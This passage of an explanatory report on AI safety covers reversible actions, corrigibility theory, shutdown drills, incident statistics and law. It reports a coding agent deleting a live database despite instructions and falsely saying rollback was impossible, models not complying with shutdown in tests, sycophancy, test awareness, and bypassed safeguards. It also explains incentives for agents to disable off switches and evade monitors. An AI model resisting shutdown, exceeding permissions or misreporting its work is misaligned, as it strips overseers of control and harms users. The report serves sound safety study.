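This calculation assumes the person reads the question. At a 1 per cent chance of error, an attentive person prevents an average loss of 10 per action for a cost of 1. Someone who approves almost everything unread and catches one error in twenty prevents a loss of only 0.5, so asking costs more than it saves. The company still loses 9.5 per action to errors, and its records show that a person approved each of those errors.

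An agent should ask for confirmation only before actions that are hard to undo, and it should state exactly what will change and whether a backup exists. "Delete 41,200 customer records with no backup?" is much harder to approve absent-mindedly than "Continue?" An assessor can look at how long reviewers take and how often they refuse. If reviewers approve hundreds of requests within a couple of seconds each and never refuse one, the confirmations are probably worthless. The company can test this by occasionally inserting a request that a careful reviewer would reject.

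### Making actions reversible

If an error does 1,000 times as much harm as interrupting someone with a question, the agent should ask when the chance of an error is above 0.1 per cent. If a backup reduces the harm to 20 times as much, that threshold rises to 5 per cent. Reversibility thus makes the system safer and also reduces the number of questions, so people are more likely to read the ones that remain.

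For a database, rollback means restoring a copy from before the change. The software makes this copy automatically before the agent starts and stores it where the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete anything. Deleted files can go to a holding area for 30 days instead of being erased. Staff should practise restoring the data, because an untested backup may not work.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent wrote that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

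The instruction did not protect Lemkin's data, and the agent's confident statement about the rollback could have made a temporary loss permanent if he had believed it. Separating the databases is a better safeguard than a stricter instruction because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

Rollback has limits. Restoring Monday's copy on Wednesday also erases what other people did on Tuesday. Rollback can't recall an email, and it may not recover a payment or make a leaked password secret again. For some of these actions, a short delay before sending leaves time for a person or a second check to stop them. The rest belong on the list of actions that always need confirmation.

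### Passing a request to a weaker model

A developer can also reduce a system's function by changing which model answers, as Anthropic did when it passed requests from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. Typically, an automated filter checks each request and sends those that raise a concern to the weaker model. The user still gets a reply, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the system refused to answer.

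Switching to a weaker model suits requests that are risky because the strong model is so capable, such as help with breaking into computers. It is a poor choice when a request is too difficult for the strong model, since the weaker one is likely to do even worse. The developer should tell users when the switch happens, or they may trust the reply more than they should. In a long task, the weaker model may also take over a half-finished job that it doesn't understand, so the software should first bring the work to a safe stopping point.

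### Testing by injecting faults

A developer can test whether the safe modes work by deliberately causing the conditions on its list. Farrell and colleagues describe tests on a robotic arm for catching space debris, for which engineers had written 20 requirements. They injected faults in a simulation and on a physical test rig, and showed that monitors running alongside the system could detect them. The tests also showed that some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation did not match what the physical hardware could do.

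For the database agent, testers could give two databases similar names, make a command fail every time, switch off the backup service or leave a question unanswered. They would record whether the agent entered the mode on the list, how long it took and what it had changed by then. They should use a copy of the real system with the same permissions and software, for the reason shown by the robotic arm example. They also need to run the same jobs without faults, because an agent that stops at everything would pass every fault test but be useless.

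The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. If the backup service fails before an agent has moved any records, the agent may stop cleanly, but it may lose data if the same fault occurs halfway through. Testers should therefore inject each fault at several points in the job, including just before and just after every step that the agent can't undo.

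## Making a system accept shutdown

A corrigible system lets a person stop it even when it has detected nothing wrong. The person may have noticed a mistake that the system missed, or may be acting on a court order unrelated to the system's work. By contrast, an agent that pauses because its backup service is down is following a rule that its developer wrote for that case. For a person to be able to stop a system, the system must not interfere, and somebody must have the authority, means and courage to give the order.

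### Why a goal is a reason to keep running

Suppose a robot scores 1 for fetching a cup of coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9. If it could disable the switch without penalty, its expected score would rise to 1. A system that always picks the plan with the highest expected score would therefore disable the switch. Stuart Russell summarises the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Conitzer, 2026, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*).

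Omohundro and Bostrom's argument applies the same reasoning to almost any goal. Some researchers have replied that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody builds in a drive for self-preservation. That is true of a calculator, and of any program that doesn't predict the effects of its own shutdown and choose between plans accordingly. Language models are an intermediate case. They can reason about being switched off, but their training and prompts shape their behaviour much less tidily than a single score would. The argument therefore doesn't predict what a particular model will do, but it does mean that developers can't assume the model will accept shutdown.

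A designer can subtract points for disobeying a stop command, but this deters a system only if the penalty exceeds what its task is worth. A penalty of 1,000 points will deter a system whose task is worth 10, but not one whose task is worth 5,000. Perez writes that Alessio Benavoli and colleagues proved that no finite penalty can express the rule that disobedience is never permissible. The designer would have to rank the stop command above every other objective, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh it. Even then, the surrounding equipment must be able to handle the stop.

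### What corrigibility requires

Nate Soares and colleagues set out four conditions in *Corrigibility* (2015), the paper on shutdown that the IEEE committee relied on. A corrigible system should:

- tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably help them;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault;
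- preserve the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even when it modifies itself or creates other systems.

These conditions require much more than shutting down on command. If a system misleads its operators about its work, they may never tell it to stop, because they won't know they need to. The last condition matters for agents that start other agents to share a job, since stopping the first agent achieves little if the others keep running.

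Soares and colleagues looked for a way to make a system that already has a goal respond correctly to shutdown. One method makes the system indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose it expects a score of 8 if it keeps working. The designer awards it exactly 8 if somebody shuts it down, so it gains nothing by preventing the shutdown. An award of 7 would give it a reason to protect itself, and an award of 9 would give it a reason to get itself shut down. Indifference also doesn't meet the third condition, because a system that scores the same either way has no reason to repair a broken button.

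In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how interruptions affect what a system learns by trial and error. For example, a warehouse robot might get more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, staff switch it off and carry it in, and it loses the reward for that trip. It may learn that outdoor work brings little reward and stay inside even on dry days, or it may learn to avoid the staff. Orseau and Armstrong called a learner safely interruptible if interruptions do not change the behaviour it eventually settles on.

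Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available choices will follow it, so a later interruption doesn't count against the action. Other methods need modification because they learn from what actually happened next, including the interruption. The result also depends on limiting how often people interrupt, since the robot can't learn about outdoor work if it never finishes any.

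Developers usually train language-model agents with methods of the second kind, so they can't assume that repeated stops during training are harmless. Safe interruptibility also concerns only what a system learns from being stopped, so it does not guarantee that a system capable of planning will let people stop it.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to give a system an incentive to keep its off switch working. In their model, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the switch.

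Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A faultless person would allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for the person to decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is good.

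Now suppose the robot is more confident and puts the chances at 95 and 5 per cent. Acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting for a faultless person is worth 9.5, so waiting is still better, but only by 1. If the person makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 9.5(1 − *e*) − *e*, or 9.5 − 10.5*e*. Waiting is then better than acting only if *e* is below about 9.5 per cent.

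| Robot's choice | 60% good, 40% bad | 95% good, 5% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless person | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time | 4.6 | 8.45 |

The less confident robot would still wait for a person who was wrong 40 per cent of the time, but a robot that was certain the action was good would do worse by waiting for anyone who ever made a mistake.

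Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². They measured its incentive to wait, Δ, as the value of waiting minus the value of its next best option:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better. The first term is therefore large when the robot is unsure and the person's choices track what is good for them. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and the second term is the loss the robot would expect if those overrulings came at random. The robot should wait when the first term is larger than the second.

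A robot does best for people when its uncertainty about what they want matches the evidence, so a designer can't simply make it as unsure as possible. A robot that has no idea what people want will let them switch it off, but it is of little use. In the model, greater uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness faster when it had more actions to choose from.

The greatest difficulty is that the robot judges how reliable the person is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. An overconfident system could treat a competent operator like the toddler, and operators need the switch most when the system is wrong and confident. The model also assumes that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch,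 consult that source and then decide for itself.

### The shutdown problem and the safety valve

The philosopher Elliott Thornley stated the difficulty more precisely in *The Shutdown Problem* (2025). He asked for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. As Perez recounts, Thornley proved three theorems showing that agents whose preferences meet modest-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

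One of his results is that patience makes this worse. Suppose an agent expects to gain 1 unit of value a day, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will permanently shut it down tonight. If it cares only about today, it would give up nothing to prevent the shutdown, but if it gives equal weight to each of the next 100 days, it would give up as much as 10 units. Customers want agents that can work patiently towards distant goals, so developers are under commercial pressure to build them despite the greater risk.

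The main objection is that the theorems describe agents with orderly preferences, and a language model's choices may change with the wording of a prompt. The theorems also show how much an agent would give up to influence the button, and this willingness does no harm if influencing the button would always require giving up more. A developer can raise the required sacrifice with good external controls, but nobody has shown that it will always be high enough. The theorems are therefore most useful for identifying designs that won't work.

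Conitzer discusses a stranger solution, which other researchers had also explored, in which the system's main goal is to shut itself down. Its second goal is to do useful work, which it pursues only if it can't shut itself down. A weak system can't reach the off switch, so it does the work, but a system powerful enough to be dangerous can reach the switch and turns itself off. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

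In his design, the system works inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The developer makes the outer one as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak, and puts a simple off switch between them. Any ability that would worry the developer should also be enough to get out of the inner sandbox. If the worry is unrestricted internet access, for example, the developer can set up a web page that shuts the system down as soon as the system visits it.

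Conitzer sketches a proof that this would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous system, but the proof needs four assumptions. The developer must foresee every dangerous ability and provide a way out for each. Abilities must grow gradually enough for a slightly weaker system to trigger the valve first. That system must really pursue the goal and press the switch immediately. People must then stop building stronger systems.

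The last assumption is the hardest to believe. A company whose product keeps switching itself off has a strong incentive to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and after a few rounds the mechanism no longer protects anyone. Conitzer raises this objection himself and presents the idea as an addition to other safeguards. He also points out that people might depend on such a system for years before it found a way to shut down.

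### Controls that do not depend on the model

In tests, some current models did not reliably comply with shutdown even when told to. This was much less common in realistic situations than in artificial ones, and nobody knows how often it happens in ordinary use. Developers should therefore train models to comply with shutdown but not rely on their compliance.

Perez distinguishes a model from the program that runs it. When asked to send an email, the model only writes a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. That program is ordinary software, so a person can stop the email, whatever the model writes, by canceling the program's password, closing its account or cutting its connection. These controls work only if the developer keeps them where the agent can't alter them, as with the logs of a sandbox.

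An agent can also be too obedient. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Software outside the model should therefore check who is giving a stop command and whether that person is authorized to give it.

### Who may stop a system, and where

Perez, a law professor, argues that stopping a machine depends as much on institutions as on engineering. He asks what can physically be stopped, who may order a stop, what evidence justifies one, and whose knowledge counts. Someone also has to decide when the machine may start again.

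People can fail to stop a machine even in the easiest case, an escalator, where anyone can see the danger and anyone may press the button. In February 2026, a man was trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past without pressing the button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Trained professionals hesitate too. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but a study cited by Perez found that they do so only about 3 per cent of the time.

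With an AI agent, even the location of the button is unclear. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene:

| Where | What it stops | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools | Work through those tools | Work through other tools | Business customer |
| The server running the agent's program | That copy of the program | The model, and copies elsewhere | Business customer or cloud company |
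| The servers running the model | The model's replies | The program, with requests already sent | Model provider |
| The processors | Computing on them | Work on other processors | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | All the equipment it feeds | Effects on other systems | Power company or data centre |

No single stop covers everything, and none can reverse a payment that has already gone through. The order of the stops also matters, because cutting the power first may destroy logs that investigators need, while stopping the model first may leave a half-finished change in a database. Trained operators at chemical plants follow a written shutdown sequence because an abrupt halt can cause an explosion. An agent needs such a sequence too, ending in one of the safe states that its developer has already defined for graceful failure.

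The evidence that a system should be stopped is often indirect. In many realistic cases, an agent drifts from its task through small steps, none of which looks alarming. One study that Perez cites found that a simple monitor could detect most violations three or four steps before they happened. Developers should therefore base shutdown triggers on whole sequences of actions. The people who notice harm first may have the least power to act on it. A bank's staff may see that an agent is making bad decisions, but they can suspend only the bank's own use of the model.

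### What the incident records show

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 using rules he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

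In 972 of these, or about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. The 241 stops break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The last row is what most people picture when they hear "kill switch", and it accounts for 13 per cent of the stops. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classified legal or institutional authority as missing in 506 cases and technology as missing in 126.

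For autonomous systems the pattern reversed, and technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. That supports building better controls into agents, but the evidence is thin because most of the 30 were vehicles and robots and only six were software agents. Resistance to being stopped appeared in only two of the 1,213 incidents. One involved a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, which is quite different from the scheming described in theoretical papers.

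The 80 per cent figure shows that people rarely interrupted the harms in this database while they were happening, but it doesn't show that four in five dangerous systems can't be stopped. The database contains things that went wrong, so it probably omits cases where someone quietly stopped a system before it did any harm. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete. When a security robot ran into a child at a shopping mall and the mall took its robots out of service within days, he recorded no stop.

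Using language models as coders adds more uncertainty. The two models agreed about 80 per cent of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60 per cent of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements under his rules, and personally decided those involving autonomous systems or physical harm. He also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed five of them. He had picked hard cases, so five in 24 isn't the error rate for the whole set, but it does show that the models' agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

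The split between missing law and missing technology is even weaker, because it depends heavily on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. There is also no measure of how much the two models agreed on it.

### What the law requires

Perez also examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements about stopping in seven. The proportion would be seven in 28 if he had counted thirteen similar American laws on companion chatbots as one. Several of the forty are voluntary documents that couldn't bind anyone. It matters more that only three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, are about stopping a system while it is running. The others mostly concern suspending a service or ending a licence.

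The best-known requirement is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply. It covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in recruitment and credit. The provider will have to build the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26, a business using the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk.

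Article 14 leaves much to the provider. The Act does not define a safe state, and it gives no public authority the power to press the stop button. The business using the system has to judge the risk largely from the provider's instructions. For general-purpose models, the European Commission has a separate power to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that power concerns whether the model is on the market. A provider could comply without having tested whether it can stop an agent mid-task.

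In Vietnam, state agencies can require the temporary suspension of an AI system after a serious incident. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in a real emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for using it.

The United States has no equivalent. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 that Congress has not passed, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined kind of incident, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its records. The bill does not specify the order of these measures, and it does not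 cover the processors or the power supply.

None of the forty documents sets out who may approve a restart or on what evidence. Perez proposes that emergency orders should name the activity to stop, give reasons and expire after a short time unless the authority makes a fresh case. This would at least force somebody to reconsider the stop, though it would not tell a developer what to fix.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

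In June 2026, the US government brought about a real stop without any law designed for the purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the company received an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

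Anthropic complied with the directive by withdrawing both models from everyone, because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the only evidence Anthropic had received was verbal. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

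The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and in the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model the company tried could do the same. This is a strong argument that the stop was disproportionate, but it comes from the company that lost business because of it. The directive is unpublished, so outsiders can't weigh the government's side.

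The government restored access in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the withdrawal. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

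The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model from a very large number of users at short notice. It is not evidence about corrigibility, because Anthropic cut off access to the models and did not need their cooperation. The order was about foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everybody because it could not separate foreign nationals from other users. A developer that can suspend access for a single region, customer or kind of use has less reason to hesitate when it needs to act.

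The conditions for restarting were the weakest part. The two sides worked them out during the stop, while customers waited, and had no agreed scale for how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. The company did not say in either statement what happened to the jobs customers' agents were running when the models became unavailable.

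### A shutdown drill

An assessor can learn more from watching a developer stop an agent than from reading its policy. The drill should use a copy of the live system with the same permissions and tools, and a realistic job, such as moving customer records with the help of several other agents. A reasonable drill has these steps:

1. Send the staff on duty the kind of evidence they would really get, such as an ambiguous alarm or a customer's complaint, without telling them when to expect it. Record how long they take to decide.
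2. Have them stop the agent. Use a network log that the agent can't alter to find the time of its last action.
3. Look for anything still running or waiting to run, including scheduled tasks, queued messages and the other agents. Check again the next day.
4. Compare the state of the data with the safe state that the developer promised.
5. Send a stop command from someone who has no authority to give it, and see whether the system rejects it and alerts the staff.
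6. Repeat the drill with the usual decision-maker unavailable, and again with one of the controls out of order.
7. Ask the staff to restart the agent. Record who approves this, what evidence they require and whether they begin with a small group of users.

The assessor should time the decision to stop the system separately from the technical stop. Suppose an agent takes one action per second, the staff need 15 minutes to decide, and the controls then take 10 seconds to work. The agent will complete about 910 actions, 900 of them before the staff decide. A faster switch could prevent at most 10 of these actions, so a rule that lets the person on duty pause the agent before investigating would help much more.

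The developer should also ask the agent to stop at various points in its work, and should report how often it complies. This tests the model, but the drill should count as a success only if the external controls would have worked regardless of the model's response. A few successes don't prove much, since twenty drills without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15 per cent.

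Some written shutdown procedures would not work in practice. The policy may name a department but no one on duty overnight, or it may require approval from the manager whose product would go offline. The "stop button" may be only a sentence in the agent's prompt. A business customer may rely on its model provider to halt the system without having agreed on how quickly the provider must respond or having tested a phone number for reaching it.

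The developer's records may also show that staff have only used the stop in demonstrations they scheduled themselves. In that case, nobody knows whether they would use it in response to an uncertain alarm. They probably won't if the only option is to shut down the service for every customer at once. If the condition for restarting is just that "the issue has been resolved", whoever is under the most pressure to restore the service will decide what that means.

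## How the principles support and obstruct one another and other safety work

Stopping an agent is easier when the other three principles are already in place. If the agent starts deleting the wrong records, a monitor that can follow its reasoning gives staff grounds to stop it, and the sandbox limits what it can reach in the meantime. The shutdown can then end in the safe mode that the developer chose for graceful failure. Corrigibility also supports transparency, since finding a fault in a model's reasoning is of little use if the model resists the retraining that would fix it.

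The principles can also get in one another's way, and together they cover only part of AI safety.

### Two research agendas

The IEEE committee drew on five research problems that Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had set out six months earlier. Paul Christiano, who sat on the committee, was one of the paper's authors. They explained the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

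- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: it earns reward when it sees no mess, so it shuts its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to check everything it throws away, so it must learn from occasional checks to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
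- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The first two problems come from giving the system the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the right objective takes too many resources to check often. The last two can arise even when the objective is right, because the system is still learning or learned from the wrong data. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small simulated worlds. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the reward they received, but failed the tests in which that reward left out something the designer cared about. This was expected, because neither algorithm had any mechanism for handling such omissions.

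The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a much broader agenda, covering risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control of systems after development, and societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that the other work fails to prevent. Its companion report adds ten principles for managing agents. The table puts each item beside the professional principle it helps most, though several help more than one.

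| IEEE principle | Problem from 2016 | Singapore research area | Singapore principle for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Scalable oversight | Control (monitoring); development (interpretability) | Traceable identity, auditability, legibility |
| Secure environments | Reward hacking, safe exploration | Risk assessment (secure test facilities) | Least privilege, validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability |
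| Graceful failure | Side effects, distributional shift | Development (robustness) | Runtime assurance, human oversight |
| Corrigibility | None directly | Control (intervention); risk assessment (loss of control) | Interruptibility |
| None of the four | | Societal resilience | |

The principles for agents are more specific than the IEEE's. Under least privilege, an agent's permissions should shrink as well as grow during a job, so an agent booking travel should lose access to someone's calendar once it has used it to choose the dates. Traceable identity means each agent has its own identifier and a record of who delegated the work. Without that, investigators may know what happened but not which of several hundred agents did it, or on whose authority. Auditability requires a log that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. Identity and auditability provide a record of an agent's actions,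 and legibility concerns the reasons for them.

None of the four principles covers societal resilience, which includes shared incident reporting, faster repair of vulnerable software and screening of synthetic DNA orders. For example, the transparency of a hospital's own AI does not help the hospital when someone else's AI attacks it.

### What the four principles leave out

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended harmful behaviour. They supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects but did not cover it. The four principles have much the same scope, so a system could satisfy all of them and still do great harm.

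Misuse is the clearest gap in the principles. A criminal's agent might explain its reasoning, stay within its permissions, ask before deleting anything and stop on command while stealing from other people's bank accounts. Developers train models to refuse such work, but the refusals are unreliable. The Singapore Consensus cites a public competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use.

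Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, removes most of the developer's safeguards, because the thief can run the model without the monitor, the sandbox or the off switch. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can do the same. Only the safeguards trained into the model remain, and retraining can undo much of that training. According to the Consensus, the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Leaving the knowledge out of the training data works better. In one experiment, filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as methods applied after training did.

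Corrigibility can worsen the concentration of power, because an obedient system serves whoever controls it, including a government that wants to watch its critics. IEEE's committee wanted designs that don't depend on their operators' virtue, but it did not suggest how to build them. Measures against misuse can also conflict with measures against concentrated power. For example, publishing a model's weights spreads power but makes misuse harder to prevent.

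A system can be biased or compromise privacy without malfunctioning. A recruitment system that learned from a company's past decisions can discriminate against women even if its reasoning is readable and its stop button works. An assessor should therefore not treat good results on the four principles as evidence that a system is fair. IEEE assigned algorithmic bias and data privacy to separate standards projects, P7003 and P7002.

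### Present harms and future ones

Critics of principles for AGI say that they take money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Their best argument is that many present harms have known remedies. The Singapore Consensus cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. It describes the science of preventing such abuse as comparatively mature, and the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, slow adoption and safeguards that users can remove. A regulator who spends a year on these obstacles could expect to protect real children, whereas no one can promise that a year spent on a system that does not exist will protect anyone. A company can also warn about distant dangers without changing the product it is selling.

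The best argument on the other side is that some safeguards take years to develop and some failures may allow no second attempt. If developers wait for clear evidence that a system will resist correction, they may get that evidence from a system they can no longer correct. According to the Consensus, early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but a habit of waiting for proof leads people to neglect whole classes of risk.

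Amodei and colleagues tried to avoid choosing between current and future AI. They thought scenarios about superintelligence could make discussion needlessly speculative, and preferred problems that researchers could study on the systems of 2016 and that would matter more as AI improved. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) likewise presents the five as problems for both current and future AI.

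Events have supported this approach. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to detect that GPT-4o had become so agreeable that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Training a chatbot on users' approval can teach it to flatter them, which is the same kind of reward hacking as the robot shutting its eyes. Researchers had described this problem nine years earlier with future systems in mind, and it was now harming ordinary people.

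But the overlap is only partial. The critics are right that the four principles do almost nothing to help the children counted in the deepfake estimate. The charge of distraction is hardest to answer for work on AGI that nobody can test on an existing system, but inspection, isolation, safe failure and shutdown can all be tested that way.

### Publishing details without helping attackers

A developer that publishes how its monitor works lets outsiders find faults in the monitor, but also helps anyone who wants to evade it. Publicity is most harmful to tripwires. Amodei and colleagues suggested planting a weakness that a well-behaved system would leave alone and stopping any system that exploited it, but they warned that a capable system might see through the trap. A published description makes that more likely, especially if it ends up in the next model's training data.

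IEEE's committee limited its call for openness to safety research, and wanted teams to weigh the risks before publishing anything else. But some safety research is also risky to publish, such as a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, because readers could use the prompts themselves.

Developers now mostly settle the conflict by publishing a summary when they release a model and giving selected testers deeper access. The IEEE's transparency standard similarly sets separate levels of transparency for the public and for safety certifiers. The Singapore Consensus proposes test facilities where an auditor can't copy the model and the developer can't see exactly which tests the auditor runs. It describes secure auditing facilities as feasible, but much of the engineering remains to be done.

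### Isolation and realistic tests

A test without outside connections is safer, but it shows less about ordinary use and may reveal to the model that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that the test results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

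Developers can put imitations inside the sandbox, such as a copy of a shop's website or a mailbox full of invented messages. This takes more work than connecting the sandbox to the real services, and a model may still recognise the messages as fake because they are too tidy. To test what they can't imitate, developers release a system in stages, much as drug companies run trials. They might start with their own staff and then add a few customers, with written conditions for widening or withdrawing access. The companion report lists this practice under validated deployment.

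With staged release, the last part of testing involves real people. The isolated stages before that therefore have to focus on harms those people could not undo, even if the developer learns less about everyday performance.

### Full logs and privacy

Investigators would like a record of everything an agent read, wrote and did. If the agent manages somebody's email, that record includes medical appointments and messages from friends who never agreed to deal with an AI, and anyone who steals the log gets all of it.

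European law includes both limits on keeping data and requirements to keep it. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. Article 19 of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply, will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

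A developer can largely satisfy both by keeping two logs and applying least privilege to the people who read them. Staff use the first log every day. It contains the time, agent, tool and outcome of each action, with codes in place of personal details. The second contains the full text in encrypted form. Only investigators can open it, and they must give a reason. The developer deletes it after a fixed period unless an incident is under investigation.

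The coded record would not reveal that an agent had used an ordinary email command to send a threatening letter, so an automated monitor should read the full text before it is stored. Google has proposed running agents inside protected hardware that keeps data encrypted even during processing, so that the company operating the computers could see less of it.

### A safe mode and an order to stop

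To fail gracefully, a system sometimes has to continue what it is doing. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that suddenly stopping is not passive for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. They suggested comparing a system's plans with a course of action known to be safe, instead of with doing nothing. But an agent designed this way has a reason to delay when a person tells it to stop, and an agent that was resisting the instruction might also write that it can't stop safely yet.

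The developer can remove the ambiguity by deciding beforehand how long a safe stop may take. Suppose an agent is moving customer records in batches, and each batch takes up to 20 seconds. The operator's order to stop starts a 30-second countdown in software that the agent can't alter. The agent accepts no new work, finishes the batch and reports what it has left undone. After 30 seconds the software cuts it off, even if the batch is unfinished. A separate emergency control skips the countdown, for cases where the agent itself is the danger.

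The companion report supports the main parts of this arrangement. Under runtime assurance, it recommends restricting an agent step by step as its behaviour departs from what is authorised. Under interruptibility, it recommends controls that can stop a task, a session or the whole system without depending on the agent. The human order thus overrides the agent's safe mode, and the developer allows the safe mode only a short delay, set in advance.

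### Obedience and refusal

A corrigible system does not have to do whatever its operators ask. It can refuse to forge an invoice and still let the person who asked switch it off, because obeying an order to stop does not require it to help with the crime.

Developers now publish rules that make this distinction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows the model to decline work it objects to, but asks it not to undermine people's ability to stop or retrain it. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, and some of its rules apply whatever a customer or user wants.

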